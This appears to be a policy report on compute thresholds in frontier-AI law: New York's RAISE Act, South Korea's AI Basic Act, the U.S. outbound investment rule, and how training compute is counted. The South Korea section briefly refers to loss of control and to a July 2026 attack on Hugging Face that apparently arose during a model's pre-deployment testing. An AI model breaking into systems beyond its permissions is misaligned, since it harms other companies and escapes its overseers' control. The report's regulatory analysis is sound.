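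Registered companies share the cost of running the system. DIGIT can impose a penalty of $1,000 a day for not filing, the same as in Illinois, and can recover any unpaid assessment. Penalties for a year without filing would total $365,000, less than 0.1 percent of the revenue of the smallest company covered. The attorney general might also be able to seek the larger penalties for developers that fail to transmit a required document.

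The act exempts accredited colleges and universities in New York when they do academic research on AI models. It also exempts Empire AI, a consortium of universities, industry and the state government. A university in another state gets no exemption if it trains or runs a frontier model in New York, although few universities could afford to train one.

Wiley concludes that New York has created another unique state standard, which is hard to reconcile with the governor's "unified benchmark". Wiley is right about how the law is administered, but a company can publish the same framework and transparency report in New York and California.

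### Preparations in late 2026

On 21 September 2026, Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time hire, Marc Gilman, a deputy director who will support the act's implementation. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reports that staff from the financial regulator were already working on implementation and that more full-time staff would follow.

The state opened its registration portal on 10 November, and large frontier developers must use it by 1 January 2027. A company whose revenue first passes $500 million in December 2026 has the same deadline, and probably won't have closed its accounts by then. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state may take action against companies that fail to register, and that a spokesperson would not explain how it would do so.

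Hochul also opened a research centre at Binghamton University that will independently evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. It has $55 million in donations and capital. The centre could give New York some of the technical expertise that California's emergency agency lacks, although the act does not require developers to give it access to their models.

Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* notes that the Department of Financial Services has issued guidance that sets quarterly deadlines for the internal-use summaries. DIGIT does not seem to have published draft regulations by late November, so developers have only the act and this guidance to work from.

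Hochul has said that she wants to build on the act. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reports that she raised the possibility of requiring safeguards such as an AI "kill switch". Such a requirement would go beyond reporting and publication, and would probably need a new state law.

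## What does South Korea require of high-performance AI?

South Korea requires developers of high-performance AI to manage its risks throughout its life cycle, monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. An AI system counts as high-performance only if its training used at least 10^26 operations and it meets two other conditions about its technology and possible effects. When the duties took effect in January 2026, the ministry said no model anywhere met all three conditions.

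### A rule in four layers

The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), dates its enactment to 21 January 2025. Article 32 sets out the safety duties, while a presidential decree sets the training-compute threshold and a notice from the science minister explains how developers must comply. The government can therefore change the threshold without a new act.

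The ministry released a draft decree in September 2025. It took public comments on a revised draft from 12 November to 22 December, according to Asia Business Daily's *Enforcement Decree of AI Basic Act Open for Public Comment*. The president signed the final text, Presidential Decree No. 36053, on 21 January 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act*). The decree and the Act both took effect the next day.

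A second Digital Policy Alert entry says that the signed decree left out provisions from the drafting phase, but the compute threshold seems to have remained. In August 2026, BSA's *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안* (2026), a software trade group's comment on the draft notice, still gave 10^26 as the current figure. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, U.S. government guidance for exporters, gives the same figure.

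| Layer | Status in early December 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Article 32 of the Act | Binding since 22 January 2026 | The duties themselves |
| Presidential Decree No. 36053 | Binding since 22 January 2026 | The figure of 10^26 and the two other conditions |
| Ministerial notice on safety duties | Apparently still a draft | Reporting deadlines, how to count compute, who is responsible after a modification |
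| Ministry's safety guidelines | Published, not binding | Detailed advice on risk management, incidents and filing |

The 10^26 threshold is legally binding because the Act delegates it to the decree. The guidelines are interpretive and not legally binding. Eichen, writing for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, incorrectly describes the decree that way too.

The notice would also bind developers, but the ministry was still consulting on a draft in August 2026 and does not seem to have issued a final version since. Until it does, developers have binding duties but only recommended deadlines and methods.

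The Assembly had amended the Act by the time it took effect. According to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026), a law firm's summary, some of the amendments took effect on 22 January and the rest were due to follow on 21 July, along with changes to the decree. The changes concern matters such as which groups need help using AI and how public bodies buy it, and do not seem to affect the compute trigger.

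### Three conditions

A system is subject to Article 32 only if all three conditions hold:

1. its cumulative training compute is at least 10^26 operations;
2. it uses state-of-the-art AI technology;
3. it could have wide and serious effects on human life, physical safety and fundamental rights.

The first figure is a total number of operations, although several Korean and American accounts give it as a speed. Eichen, for instance, writes "floating point operations per second". Reaching that speed would take about 100 billion of Nvidia's H100 chips.

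The draft decree contained only the compute figure and a reference to criteria that the minister would publish (Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*). The other two conditions were in the draft notice, which the ministry could have changed more easily than the decree. CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, asked the ministry in October 2025 to put all three conditions in the decree. BSA's account of the final decree suggests that the ministry did so.

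The draft notice defined "state of the art" by comparison with the technology in current AI systems, so a model could meet the condition at its release but not two years later. An inefficient model with mediocre results might never meet it, even if its developer used 2 × 10^26 operations to train it.

The extra conditions make the Korean trigger narrower than the EU's, because passing the compute threshold is not enough by itself. They cannot bring in models below the threshold, so Article 32 does not apply to a very capable model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, whatever its effects. The European Commission, by contrast, can designate a model below the EU threshold.

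### How many models qualify

At a press briefing on 20 January 2026, Kim Kyeong-man, head of the ministry's AI policy office, said that no AI in Korea or abroad met the criteria. ZDNet Korea's *정부 "AI기본법, 위험 대비 제도일 뿐…과도 규제 아냐"* (2026) reports that he described the duty as a precaution against far more powerful future models, not as regulation of present technology. The Act's other rules apply much more widely. The ministry estimated that the Act affects about 1,800 of the country's roughly 2,500 AI companies, according to SBS's *AI 기본법 시행 앞두고…정부 "규제보다 진흥"*.

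After the Act took effect, vice minister Ryu Je-myung wrote that Article 32 was meant for "superintelligence-class" AI that even the leading global companies had not reached, and that no superintelligent AI of around 10^26 operations existed (ZDNet Korea's *글로벌진출 위해 AI신뢰 갖춰야...정부, 기업 지원하겠다* (2026)).

Ryu's explanation is doubtful, because none of the three conditions mentions superintelligence and California uses the same number to identify companies it already regulates. Kim's version is easier to defend, because a model can exceed 10^26 and still not meet one of the other conditions. The reports of both statements give no compute figures for particular models, so they don't show which condition the leading models supposedly failed.

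In September 2025, Asia Business Daily reported that no model had yet reached the compute threshold, but that the government expected developers to release some that would.

### What a developer must do

Article 32 requires a developer to identify, assess and mitigate risks at every stage of the system's life cycle, and to set up a risk-management system to monitor and respond to safety incidents. The developer must also send the ministry the results of both. In this report's terms, the first two are process duties and the filing is a notification duty. The law sets no level of risk at which a developer must hold back a release.

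The guidelines, as Eichen describes them, make the first duty a recurring process. The developer looks for systemic risks, errors, bias, security flaws and ways to misuse the system, using research, past incidents and adversarial testing. It updates its documents every quarter. It then ranks the risks by factors such as severity, likelihood and how manageable they are.

People from several disciplines should carry out the assessment, and they should be independent of the teams that develop, sell and market the system. They can work for the developer, whereas Illinois will require an outside auditor. After the developer chooses safeguards, it needs approval for them from more senior levels as the risk rises. It then repeats the assessment to check that the safeguards work.

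Under the guidelines, the developer should have written criteria for incidents, continuous monitoring and a dedicated response team that can call on outside experts. It should also train everyone who works on the system in the response procedures.

Developers should file their documents within three months of determining that a system meets the conditions, and again within one month if a modification increases the risk or they discover a new risk. The three months run from the developer's own determination, so a company that never decides it is covered has no filing date. The EU's two-week period is harder to postpone because it starts when a provider knows that its model will pass a compute threshold.

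The rules also cover foreign developers whose systems may affect users in Korea. A company without a Korean office must appoint a representative in Korea if its total revenue in the previous year was at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million), its AI services revenue was at least 10 billion won, or it averaged at least a million daily users in Korea. The company is responsible for the representative's violations as if they were its own, according to BSA's comment on the draft decree, *「인공지능 발전과 신뢰 기반 조성 등에 관한 기본법」시행령 (안)* (2025).

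### Reporting an incident within 24 hours

Both the guidelines and the draft notice call for three reports. The developer reports the incident within 24 hours of becoming aware of it, describes its first response within seven days, and reports the outcome within 15 days. Under the draft notice, the seven-day and 15-day periods run from the date of the first report. The last report must cover the cause, the extent of the damage, the removal of any remaining risk and a plan to prevent a recurrence.

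South Korea defines an incident much more broadly than California does. The guidelines define it as an event with a significant impact on life, safety, fundamental rights or public safety, with examples that include illegal outputs, exposure of personal data, and loss of control. The draft notice counts any case in which a risk to life, physical safety or fundamental rights materialises through an AI failure. BSA points out that the fundamental rights in the Korean constitution include privacy, property, free expression and the choice of an occupation. A chatbot that revealed one customer's home address might therefore cause a reportable incident, whereas most of California's definitions require an injury or a catastrophe.

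The guidelines list loss of control as an example, so an attack like the one on Hugging Face in July 2026 would be easier to classify in Korea than in California. It would still be unclear whether the model met the conditions, whether the harm to the other company was significant enough, and whether the rules cover an unreleased model. The last point is unclear because the Act defines a developer as someone who develops and provides AI, but Article 32 covers the whole life cycle, including testing.

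BSA considers the definitions too vague and the deadlines too short. It argues that companies may report minor errors to be safe, or assess fewer risks so that fewer events count as incidents. It also asks when the 24 hours begin, since a company may suspect an incident days before it can confirm one. In New York, the period begins once a company reasonably believes an incident has occurred. BSA would prefer it to begin only once the company has confirmed the incident, which would let a slow investigation delay the report.

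### When a modifier becomes responsible

The safety duties normally fall on the company that trained the system. Under the guidelines, another company can take them on by changing it substantially. Eichen lists the following examples:

- retraining at least a third of its parameters (Eichen's text has "retaining", probably a misprint);
- fine-tuning that changes the system's scope or risks;
- changing its architecture;
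- combining it with high-impact AI, Korea's separate category for AI in sensitive uses such as healthcare, hiring and lending;
- deploying it in a way that expands its use.

These tests depend mostly on what the modification does, while the EU's one-third test measures training compute.

The draft notice holds whoever modifies a system responsible if the changes bring it into the category. It counts all computation related to training, including data preparation and fine-tuning, but lets a developer exclude computation that did not substantially improve performance.

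Suppose one company trains a model with 9.6 × 10^25 operations and another fine-tunes it with 6 × 10^24 more, for a total of 1.02 × 10^26. If the other two conditions hold, the second company takes on every duty under Article 32 after doing about 6 percent of the computation, and the first company has none.

BSA objects that the second company would have to assess risks from training data and design decisions that it never saw. It wants the notice to limit a modifier's duties to the risks of the modifier's own changes. That seems reasonable for the modifier, but it would leave nobody responsible for the risks of the original training, because the first company's model stayed below the threshold and BSA's comment does not propose extending the duties to that company.

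The second company might also argue that its fine-tuning only adapted the model to a task and did not make it perform better. The draft does not define a substantial contribution, so it is unclear whether this argument would bring the total back below 10^26.

### Orders, fines and the grace period

If the ministry suspects a breach of Article 32, it can demand documents, inspect a company's offices and order it to correct the breach. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,300. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that the government fines only companies that ignore such orders.

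That description does not seem to fit every part of the Act. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy*, an analysis by the Washington think tank ITIF, lists penalties for failing to disclose the use of AI, failing to appoint a representative, and defying orders, but no fine for breaching the safety duties themselves. For high-performance AI, then, a developer apparently risks a fine only for defying an order. One that never assessed its system's risks would first receive an order to do so, and would risk a fine only if it refused.

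For a company with revenue of 1 trillion won, the maximum fine is 0.003 percent of revenue, a thousandth of the share the European Commission can take. A large laboratory could easily pay it, so the order itself and the publicity from defying the government probably matter more.

The ministry has also promised a grace period from January 2026 until at least 22 January 2027, during which it will generally not open investigations or impose fines, except in cases such as deaths or serious human rights violations (ZDNet Korea's *정부, AI기본법 시행 임박…"AI 산업 진흥·신뢰 우선* (2026)). A support desk gives companies confidential advice. Officials said they might extend the period, depending on international standards and market conditions.

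CCIA had asked for an enforcement moratorium of at least six months, preferably a year. BSA had wanted the government to suspend the duties themselves, because companies would still have to obey the law, hand over documents and admit inspectors even without the threat of fines. The ministry met part of this objection by deferring most investigations as well as fines. The duties still apply, however, and Eichen notes that the ministry can issue corrective orders during the grace period. If no model qualifies as high-performance AI, the deferral has made no difference to that category so far.

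### Industry's criticism and the ministry's answers

ITIF, CCIA and BSA want South Korea to stop using training compute to decide which systems count as high-performance AI. ITIF calls compute an unreliable predictor of risk. It wants the country's AI Safety Institute to test systems after deployment, monitor failures and publish its findings. This would measure risk more directly, but too late for dangers that arise during testing before deployment, as the Hugging Face break-in did.

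CCIA objects less to the duties, which it calls "not onerous" and in line with what companies already do voluntarily, than to who has them. It cites DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that it considers as capable as models above the threshold but that used too little compute to be covered. Adding two more conditions to the threshold does not address this objection. CCIA also argues that a compute test could discriminate against U.S. companies and conflict with South Korea's trade commitments. That argument is weaker, since the threshold applies to developers from every country and the ministry says that no American model meets the test either.

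BSA, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, which could have to comply, argues that compute is not directly correlated with risk and that the government would have to keep updating the threshold. In December 2025 it asked for a procedure for developers to submit test results to show that their models posed no wide and serious danger. In principle, the third condition lets a developer argue this.

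All three conditions apply to AI systems, but both trade groups want them to apply to models. One language model can be part of hundreds of systems, such as translation tools and chatbots, and CCIA fears that the model's developer would have to repeat the risk assessment for each. The objection is sound, because these products are built on an existing model and the compute figure describes that model.

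The ministry generally responds that the safety rules are a minimum. Ryu compared them to a car's brakes and said they operate only where life or fundamental rights are at risk. He also rejected the criticism that South Korea was regulating before everyone else, pointing to rules in the EU, China and California, and promised that the country would not be the first to apply any rule. But two days before the Act took effect, officials had presented its safety duties for frontier AI as a world first. Ryu was right that South Korea was not first, because the EU's and California's duties for such models already applied.

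Kim conceded the law was not perfect and said the ministry would work on amendments while applying it. In March 2026 the ministry set up a review group of academics, industry associations, including BSA, and civil society organisations. BSA expects the group to consider whether cumulative compute is still the right measure, whether the duties should attach to models or systems, and who should bear them. It has asked the ministry to delay the notice until the group finishes, so that companies don't build procedures around rules that may soon change.

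In September 2026 the ministry was still rewriting another part of the framework, its guidelines on high-impact AI, according to 서울신문's *[단독] 생명·안전 침해 땐 ‘AI 책임’ 부과… “한국, 속도 늦출 여유 없다* (2026). The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said at the time that the country needed responsible development more than a slower pace.

Delaying the safety notice matters little as long as no model qualifies. If a model qualifies before the ministry issues the notice, its developer will have to respond to incidents under Article 32, but the 24-hour report will still be only a recommendation.

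## Which compute triggers are left in U.S. federal law?

The only compute trigger still in force in U.S. federal law at the end of 2025 applied to investors. The Treasury Department's outbound investment rule bans some investments in Chinese AI developers and requires notice of others, partly according to how much computation the developer has used. In October 2026 the department proposed to remove the compute figures from this rule too, and to ban the investments whose treatment now depends on them.

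### The triggers that disappeared

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. It required companies to report planned and finished training runs above 10^26 operations, how they protected the models' weights, and how the models performed in adversarial tests. The threshold was 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office.

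The Commerce Department had by then issued two proposed rules related to the order. One, from September 2024, would have required quarterly reports from companies above 10^26 operations. The department never adopted it, and the revocation removed the order it was meant to carry out.

The other proposal, from January 2024, would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to report any training run by those customers that could produce a large model useful for cyberattacks. The department does not seem to have finished this rule either. It could still adopt the identity checks, because they rest on a January 2021 order from Trump's first term that the revocation did not affect.

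The licence requirement for exporting the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations was probably still in the text of the export regulations on 31 December 2025, because the Commerce Department does not seem to have published the formal rescission it promised in May. On a strict count, the requirement would be a sixth trigger in law, although no exporter had to comply with it.

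The executive branch created all of these measures, so a new administration could drop them without a vote in Congress. The outbound investment rule also began with Biden's Executive Order 14105 of August 2023, but Trump kept it.

### Who must comply, and whose money is restricted

The rule is Part 850 of title 31 of the Code of Federal Regulations. It has applied since 2 January 2025 and covers AI, quantum technology and semiconductors. In the preamble to the final rule, *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024), the US Treasury argues that American investors not only provide capital but also lend a company prestige, help to manage it, and introduce it to customers, staff and further investors. Treasury is concerned that this help would speed up China's military, intelligence, surveillance and hacking capabilities. Because the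 rule's aim is national security, it is doubtful that its ban counts as a safety standard.

The duties fall on U.S. persons, meaning citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, companies organised under U.S. law and their foreign branches, and anyone physically in the United States. US Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) covers less obvious cases. A foreign subsidiary of an American company is not a U.S. person, but its parent must take all reasonable steps to stop it from making a banned investment. An American on the investment committee of a foreign fund may not vote for a deal that would be banned for an American fund, but can avoid a violation by staying out of the decision.

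The other party to the deal is a "covered foreign person", normally a person or company from a country of concern that carries out an activity the rule lists, such as developing an AI system above a compute threshold. China, including Hong Kong and Macau, is the only country of concern under the current rule. A company counts as Chinese if it is incorporated in China or has its headquarters or main place of business there. It also counts if Chinese persons own at least half of it, even if its head office is in Singapore.

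A holding company outside China can be covered because of where it earns or spends its money. Suppose a Singapore firm owns shares in two covered Chinese AI developers and gets 30 percent of its net income from one and 21 percent from the other. Together they provide more than 50 percent of its net income, so the firm is itself a covered foreign person.

The rule covers only certain transactions, including buying shares, lending money that can convert into shares, setting up a joint venture, and building a new operation in China. Publicly traded shares are exempt, so an American can buy stock in a listed Chinese AI company. The rule mostly affects private deals, in which an investor is more likely to give advice along with the money.

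### How compute sorts a deal

The department uses three compute thresholds, which the law firm Pillsbury lists in a chart. They are shown below with the treatment proposed in October 2026.

| AI system the Chinese company develops | Current rule | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with more than 10^25 operations | Banned | Banned |
| Trained with more than 10^24 operations, mainly on biological sequence data | Banned | Banned |
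| Any other system trained with more than 10^23 operations | Must be notified | Banned |
| Trained with 10^23 operations or fewer | Outside the rule unless its purpose brings it in | Banned |

An AI system's intended use can trigger the rules regardless of how much compute was used to train it. An investment is banned if the Chinese company develops an AI system exclusively for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use, or intends it for such use. An investment requires notification if the system is intended for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a computer system) or the control of robots.

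A deal that would otherwise only require notification is also banned if the target company is on one of several U.S. government lists, such as the Commerce Department's Entity List of foreign organisations subject to export restrictions.

The rule separately bans investment in companies that develop or sell certain supercomputers, but that threshold is a speed of at least 100 petaflops (10^17 operations per second) in a standard number format and within a limited volume.

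### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, an American venture fund wants to buy 5 percent of a private startup in Hangzhou for $20 million. The startup has trained one language model, with no military purpose, and is not on any U.S. list. The fund is a U.S. person, the startup is Chinese, and buying the shares is a covered transaction, so the outcome depends on how much compute the startup used to train the model.

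The Treasury Department publishes no list of covered companies and does not review deals in advance, so the fund cannot look up whether the startup is covered. Treasury expects investors to make a "reasonable and diligent inquiry" and treats those who don't as knowing whatever they would have found out. The fund should therefore ask how many parameters the model has, how much data the startup used, and how many chips it ran and for how long. It should also ask the startup to guarantee the answers in the investment contract.

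The startup replies that the model has 100 billion parameters and that it trained on 15 trillion tokens. The formula in the European Commission's guidelines, six times parameters times tokens, gives a reasonable estimate:

- 6 × (1 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 operations.

A run of 9 × 10^24 operations is above 10^23 and below 10^25, so the fund may invest but must notify the department within 30 days of completing the deal. The fund can check the startup's figure against the hardware it used. If each chip sustained 4 × 10^14 operations per second, the run needed 6.25 million chip-hours, or about 130 days on 2,000 chips. If the startup claims to have used 500 such chips for two months, its figures are inconsistent and the fund would have to ask again.

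The result would change if the startup had distilled its model from a larger one that took 2 × 10^25 operations to train. Under the department's guidance, the compute of both models counts when one is developed by transferring knowledge from the other. The total would be 2.9 × 10^25, and the fund could not invest. The guidance makes no exception for a larger model that somebody else trained, so the investor may need a compute figure that the startup itself does not know.

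If the fund invests after a proper inquiry and learns about the larger model four months later, it must notify the department within 30 days of finding out. It has no general duty to keep monitoring the startup. If the startup trains a new model with 3 × 10^25 operations the following year, the original investment remains lawful unless the fund had reason to expect that model when it invested. It would have had reason if the startup had promised in its pitch document to spend the fund's $20 million on such a run. Buying more shares after the new run would be a separate transaction, and the rule would ban it.

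The rule does not require the startup to report its training runs, test its models or publish anything, and it does not limit how much compute the startup may use. If the startup refuses to answer the fund's questions, the fund bears the risk. The compute trigger therefore depends on figures the startup has no duty to provide, which makes it harder to apply than the European or Californian triggers, where the developer calculates its own total.

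### Penalties and early use

The department can impose a civil penalty on an investor that breaks the rule. When the rule was issued, the maximum was the greater of $368,136, adjusted each year for inflation, and twice the value of the transaction. For the Hangzhou deal, the maximum would be $40 million. The department can also force an investor to sell its stake in a banned deal, and it can refer criminal violations to the attorney general. The Treasury secretary can exempt a deal in the national interest.

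KSAT's *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Treasury Department fined a U.S. company $200,000 for not reporting a subsidiary's $92,500 investment in a Chinese AI and robotics company. The article does not specify whether compute played any part, but it need not have, because a deal involving AI intended to control robots must be reported at any level of training compute.

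Investors notified the US Treasury of about 100 investments in semiconductors and AI between January 2025 and October 2026, according to the department's proposed new rule, *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). The Treasury does not break the figure down, so the number of deals that were notifiable because of compute is unknown. The figure also leaves out deals that investors dropped because of the ban, since they had nothing to notify.

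### What the COINS Act changed

Congress gave the programme its own statute in the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act of 2025 (COINS Act), which Trump signed on 18 December 2025 as part of the annual defence bill. Until then the programme had depended on an executive order and a declared national emergency. The law firm Steptoe's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Outbound Investment Rules* describes a separate statutory basis as one of the act's main purposes. A president can no longer abolish the programme simply by revoking the order, although the act leaves the Treasury Department wide discretion over the details.

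The compute thresholds are among those details. The act lists "artificial intelligence systems" among both the technologies it may prohibit and those it may make notifiable, but gives no number to separate the two groups, as Pillsbury's chart shows. It authorises the Treasury Department to set technical parameters for each group. So the act neither kept nor repealed the 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 figures.

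The act also added hypersonic systems and high-performance computing to the technologies the programme covers, and Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia to the countries of concern. It named Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro as well, but the department says Venezuela does not qualify because that government no longer exists. National Law Review's *US Treasury's COINS Act Proposal Would Broaden AI Investment Prohibitions* (2026) predicts that China will remain the practical focus, because sanctions already block most American investment in the four added countries.

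The act's changes take effect only through new regulations, which the department must issue by 13 March 2027. Skadden's *US Treasury's 'Reverse CFIUS' Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026) notes that the existing programme continues until then. The compute thresholds on 31 December 2025 were therefore the same as on 2 January.

### The proposal to drop the numbers

The regulations the Treasury Department proposed on 22 October 2026 would ban covered investments in any company from a country of concern that develops a "super intelligence system", whatever the system's training compute or purpose. In practice the term covers ordinary AI, not only very powerful models. It comes from a September 2026 executive order that told agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in certain documents.

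The definition is broad enough to include applications that run on generative models, AI-enabled robots and autonomous vehicles, according to Holland & Knight's *No Quantum Of Solace* (2026). A company would also count as a developer if it extended the capability of someone else's model, for instance by building an agent on top of it. The only express exclusion is for internal, non-commercial use of an off-the-shelf system. The firm concludes that the ban would probably cover most Chinese companies with an AI-enabled product.

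The proposal would ban the Hangzhou deal at 9 × 10^24 operations, and would ban it even if the startup had trained no model and sold a translation app built on another company's model. The fund would no longer need to estimate training compute, but it would have to show that a target did not develop AI at all, which may be hard when the target is a modern software company.

The department says it abandoned the thresholds because "no single measure, benchmark, or threshold is currently sufficient to distinguish advanced models" and because end uses have become harder to separate. The first reason is a fair criticism of compute thresholds, especially when a small distilled model can inherit much of a larger one's ability. It is a weaker argument for banning all deals, because a threshold that misses some advanced models can still exclude obviously minor ones. For example, the department could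 keep 10^23 as a floor and ban all deals above it.

The act does not require a flat ban, and National Law Review expects the choice of one to attract substantial comment. The department has asked for alternatives that would serve the same goal, so the thresholds could return in the final text. Comments are due on 7 December 2026.

The proposed exception for investments of $50,000 or less would cover only notifiable deals, according to Holland & Knight, although KSAT reports that the new rule as a whole would apply only above that amount. No AI deal would be merely notifiable under the proposal, so an American who put $10,000 into a private Chinese AI startup could still break the law. The proposal would also let investors ask the department for a non-binding view on whether a planned deal is banned, once they had a binding document with its main terms.

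The current thresholds will apply until the new regulations take effect, and the department does not intend to apply those regulations retroactively. If the final version matches the proposal, a ban without a compute threshold will replace the last operating federal compute trigger in 2027.

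## How is training compute counted, and which models are caught?

Developers count their own training compute under all of these laws, but only the European Commission has published final, detailed rules on how to count it. Elsewhere, a model close to the threshold can fall above or below it, depending on what its developer includes. By June 2025, Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates the size of training runs, had counted more than 30 models trained with about 10^25 operations or more.

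### What each law adds up

Published estimates of training compute usually cover only the final pre-training run, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large general dataset. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that there is no agreed standard for measuring the rest. The rest includes fine-tuning (further training on narrower data) and reinforcement learning (in which the model attempts tasks and training favours the attempts that score well). Developers also use compute to produce synthetic data, which consists of training examples written by a model.

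According to the Future of Privacy Forum's summary of SB 53, California counts the compute used for the original training run and for later fine-tuning or modifications. The later compute counts if the developer does the work. New York's final law follows California's on which models it covers, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Neither state's definition mentions synthetic data.

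The European Commission's guidelines start from the broader rule that a provider should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes the compute used to generate synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, even if the provider discards most of that data. If a model writes 100 samples and the provider trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. A provider that merges existing models or starts from an existing model's weights must also add the compute used to train those models.

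The guidelines leave out several other costs:

- generating synthetic data that anyone can access;
- testing the model, including adversarial testing;
- research from which only the staff learn, such as failed experiments;
- training the larger model from which the provider distils a smaller one;
- training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning.

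These rules apply to the 10^25 threshold. For the lower 10^23 threshold, which it uses to help decide whether a model is general-purpose, the Commission counts only the computation that directly updates the model's parameters. Compute used to generate synthetic data can therefore count towards the 10^25 threshold but not the 10^23 threshold.

Chips can work faster with less precise numbers, but under the guidelines every operation counts equally, whatever its precision. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, New York's definition covers both integer and floating-point operations, so a developer could not avoid it by training with integers.

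### One model, several totals

Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations to pre-train a model. One of its older models writes synthetic training text, and the developer keeps a tenth of it. The developer then fine-tunes the new model and improves it with reinforcement learning. The South Korean column follows the ministry's draft notice, which is not yet binding.

| Work | Operations | EU | California and New York | South Korea |
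|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 7 × 10^25 | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Writing private synthetic text | 1.5 × 10^25 | Counts in full | Unclear | Counts, but the developer might exclude the discarded part |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 2 × 10^25 | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Testing the finished model | 5 × 10^24 | Does not count | Probably does not count | Probably does not count |
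| **Total** | | **1.05 × 10^26** | **9 × 10^25 or 1.05 × 10^26** | **9.15 × 10^25 to 1.05 × 10^26** |

The model is ten times over the EU's threshold under any counting method, so the choice of method doesn't matter there. In California and New York, the developer is covered only if writing the synthetic text counts as part of training. The developer could argue that preparing data comes before training, and the state could answer that the text had no other purpose. South Korea's draft notice excludes computation that did not substantially improve performance. The computation used to write the discarded text is an obvious candidate for exclusion, and leaving it out would bring the total below 10^26.

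The U.S. outbound investment rule would give a much higher figure. Training on the output of an older, larger model is a form of distillation, so the older model's training would count as well. If that training had taken 6 × 10^25 operations, the total would be at least 1.5 × 10^26. The EU's guidelines exclude the older model's training but count the compute used to generate its text.

These differences matter more when pre-training uses a smaller share of the computation. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes fine-tuning and similar improvements as far less compute-intensive than pre-training, but in the example above synthetic data and later training account for a third of the European total. As developers use more compute for these stages, whether a model is caught will more often depend on the counting rules.

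The state laws are also unclear about companies that improve someone else's model. Under California's vetoed SB 1047, a covered model would have become a new covered model once a developer had fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10^25 operations. SB 53 has no such threshold. Davis Wright Tremaine says that companies that only use, host or license other developers' models, or build applications on them, are not frontier developers in New York, but retraining a model goes further than any of these. New York's law lets a large developer argue that somebody else caused an alleged harm, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. A developer could use that argument if another company had removed its model's safeguards.

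### Who counts, and who checks

Under the EU guidelines, a provider may use either of the formulas described earlier or any other method if, in its best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30 percent. It must document its assumptions. When it notifies the Commission, it gives the figure to two significant digits, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and explains how it arrived at that number.

Because of the margin, a provider that estimates 8 × 10^24 operations in good faith might have used up to 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. It would not have to notify the Commission based on that estimate, but under the guidelines it should keep monitoring its compute for as long as it develops the model, including after release. A provider that released a model at 9 × 10^24 and later trained it with another 2 × 10^24 would cross the threshold.

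The Commission's worked examples show how someone with access to the records could check a compute figure. One model trained for 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. The Commission assumed that the chips reached half their peak speed and calculated 6.5 × 10^23 operations. The number of parameters alone would not be enough to check it. In the examples, a model with 600 million parameters used 1.3 × 10^23 operations, while one six times its size used 7.5 × 10^22 because it trained on much less data.

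If a provider's model exceeds 10^25 FLOP, its duties apply from the moment the model meets the condition, even if the provider does not notify the Commission. However, the Commission cannot enforce those duties until it learns of the model.

California requires less information. The public report on a new model does not have to include its training compute, and a company that concludes it used 9 × 10^25 operations does not have to file anything. The attorney general could investigate, but would need a reason to doubt a figure the company never had to disclose.

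Outside auditors could fill part of this gap. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes giving them secure access to confidential information, including how a company allocates its compute. Most third-party assessments now rely on public information and products, which would rarely show how much synthetic data a developer generated or discarded.

### How many models pass each number

Epoch's count of more than 30 models at about 10^25 operations is an estimate, because developers of closed models seldom publish their training compute. It covers models worldwide, some of which may not be on the EU market. The list of systemic-risk models that the AI Act requires the Commission to publish would give a firmer count, although it would depend on providers' notifications.

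The number of models above the EU threshold was still growing in 2026. In April, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models were likely to pass it in the coming months. This forecast fits Jack Clark's early prediction about the threshold.

The largest estimate from mid-2025 is Epoch's figure of about 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. That is about five times the American and Korean threshold of 10^26 and 50 times the EU's. If the estimate is even roughly right, Asia Business Daily was wrong to report two months later that no model had reached South Korea's compute threshold. The ministry's later statement that no model met all three Korean conditions could still be correct, because the ministry may have judged that Grok 4 failed one of the other two.

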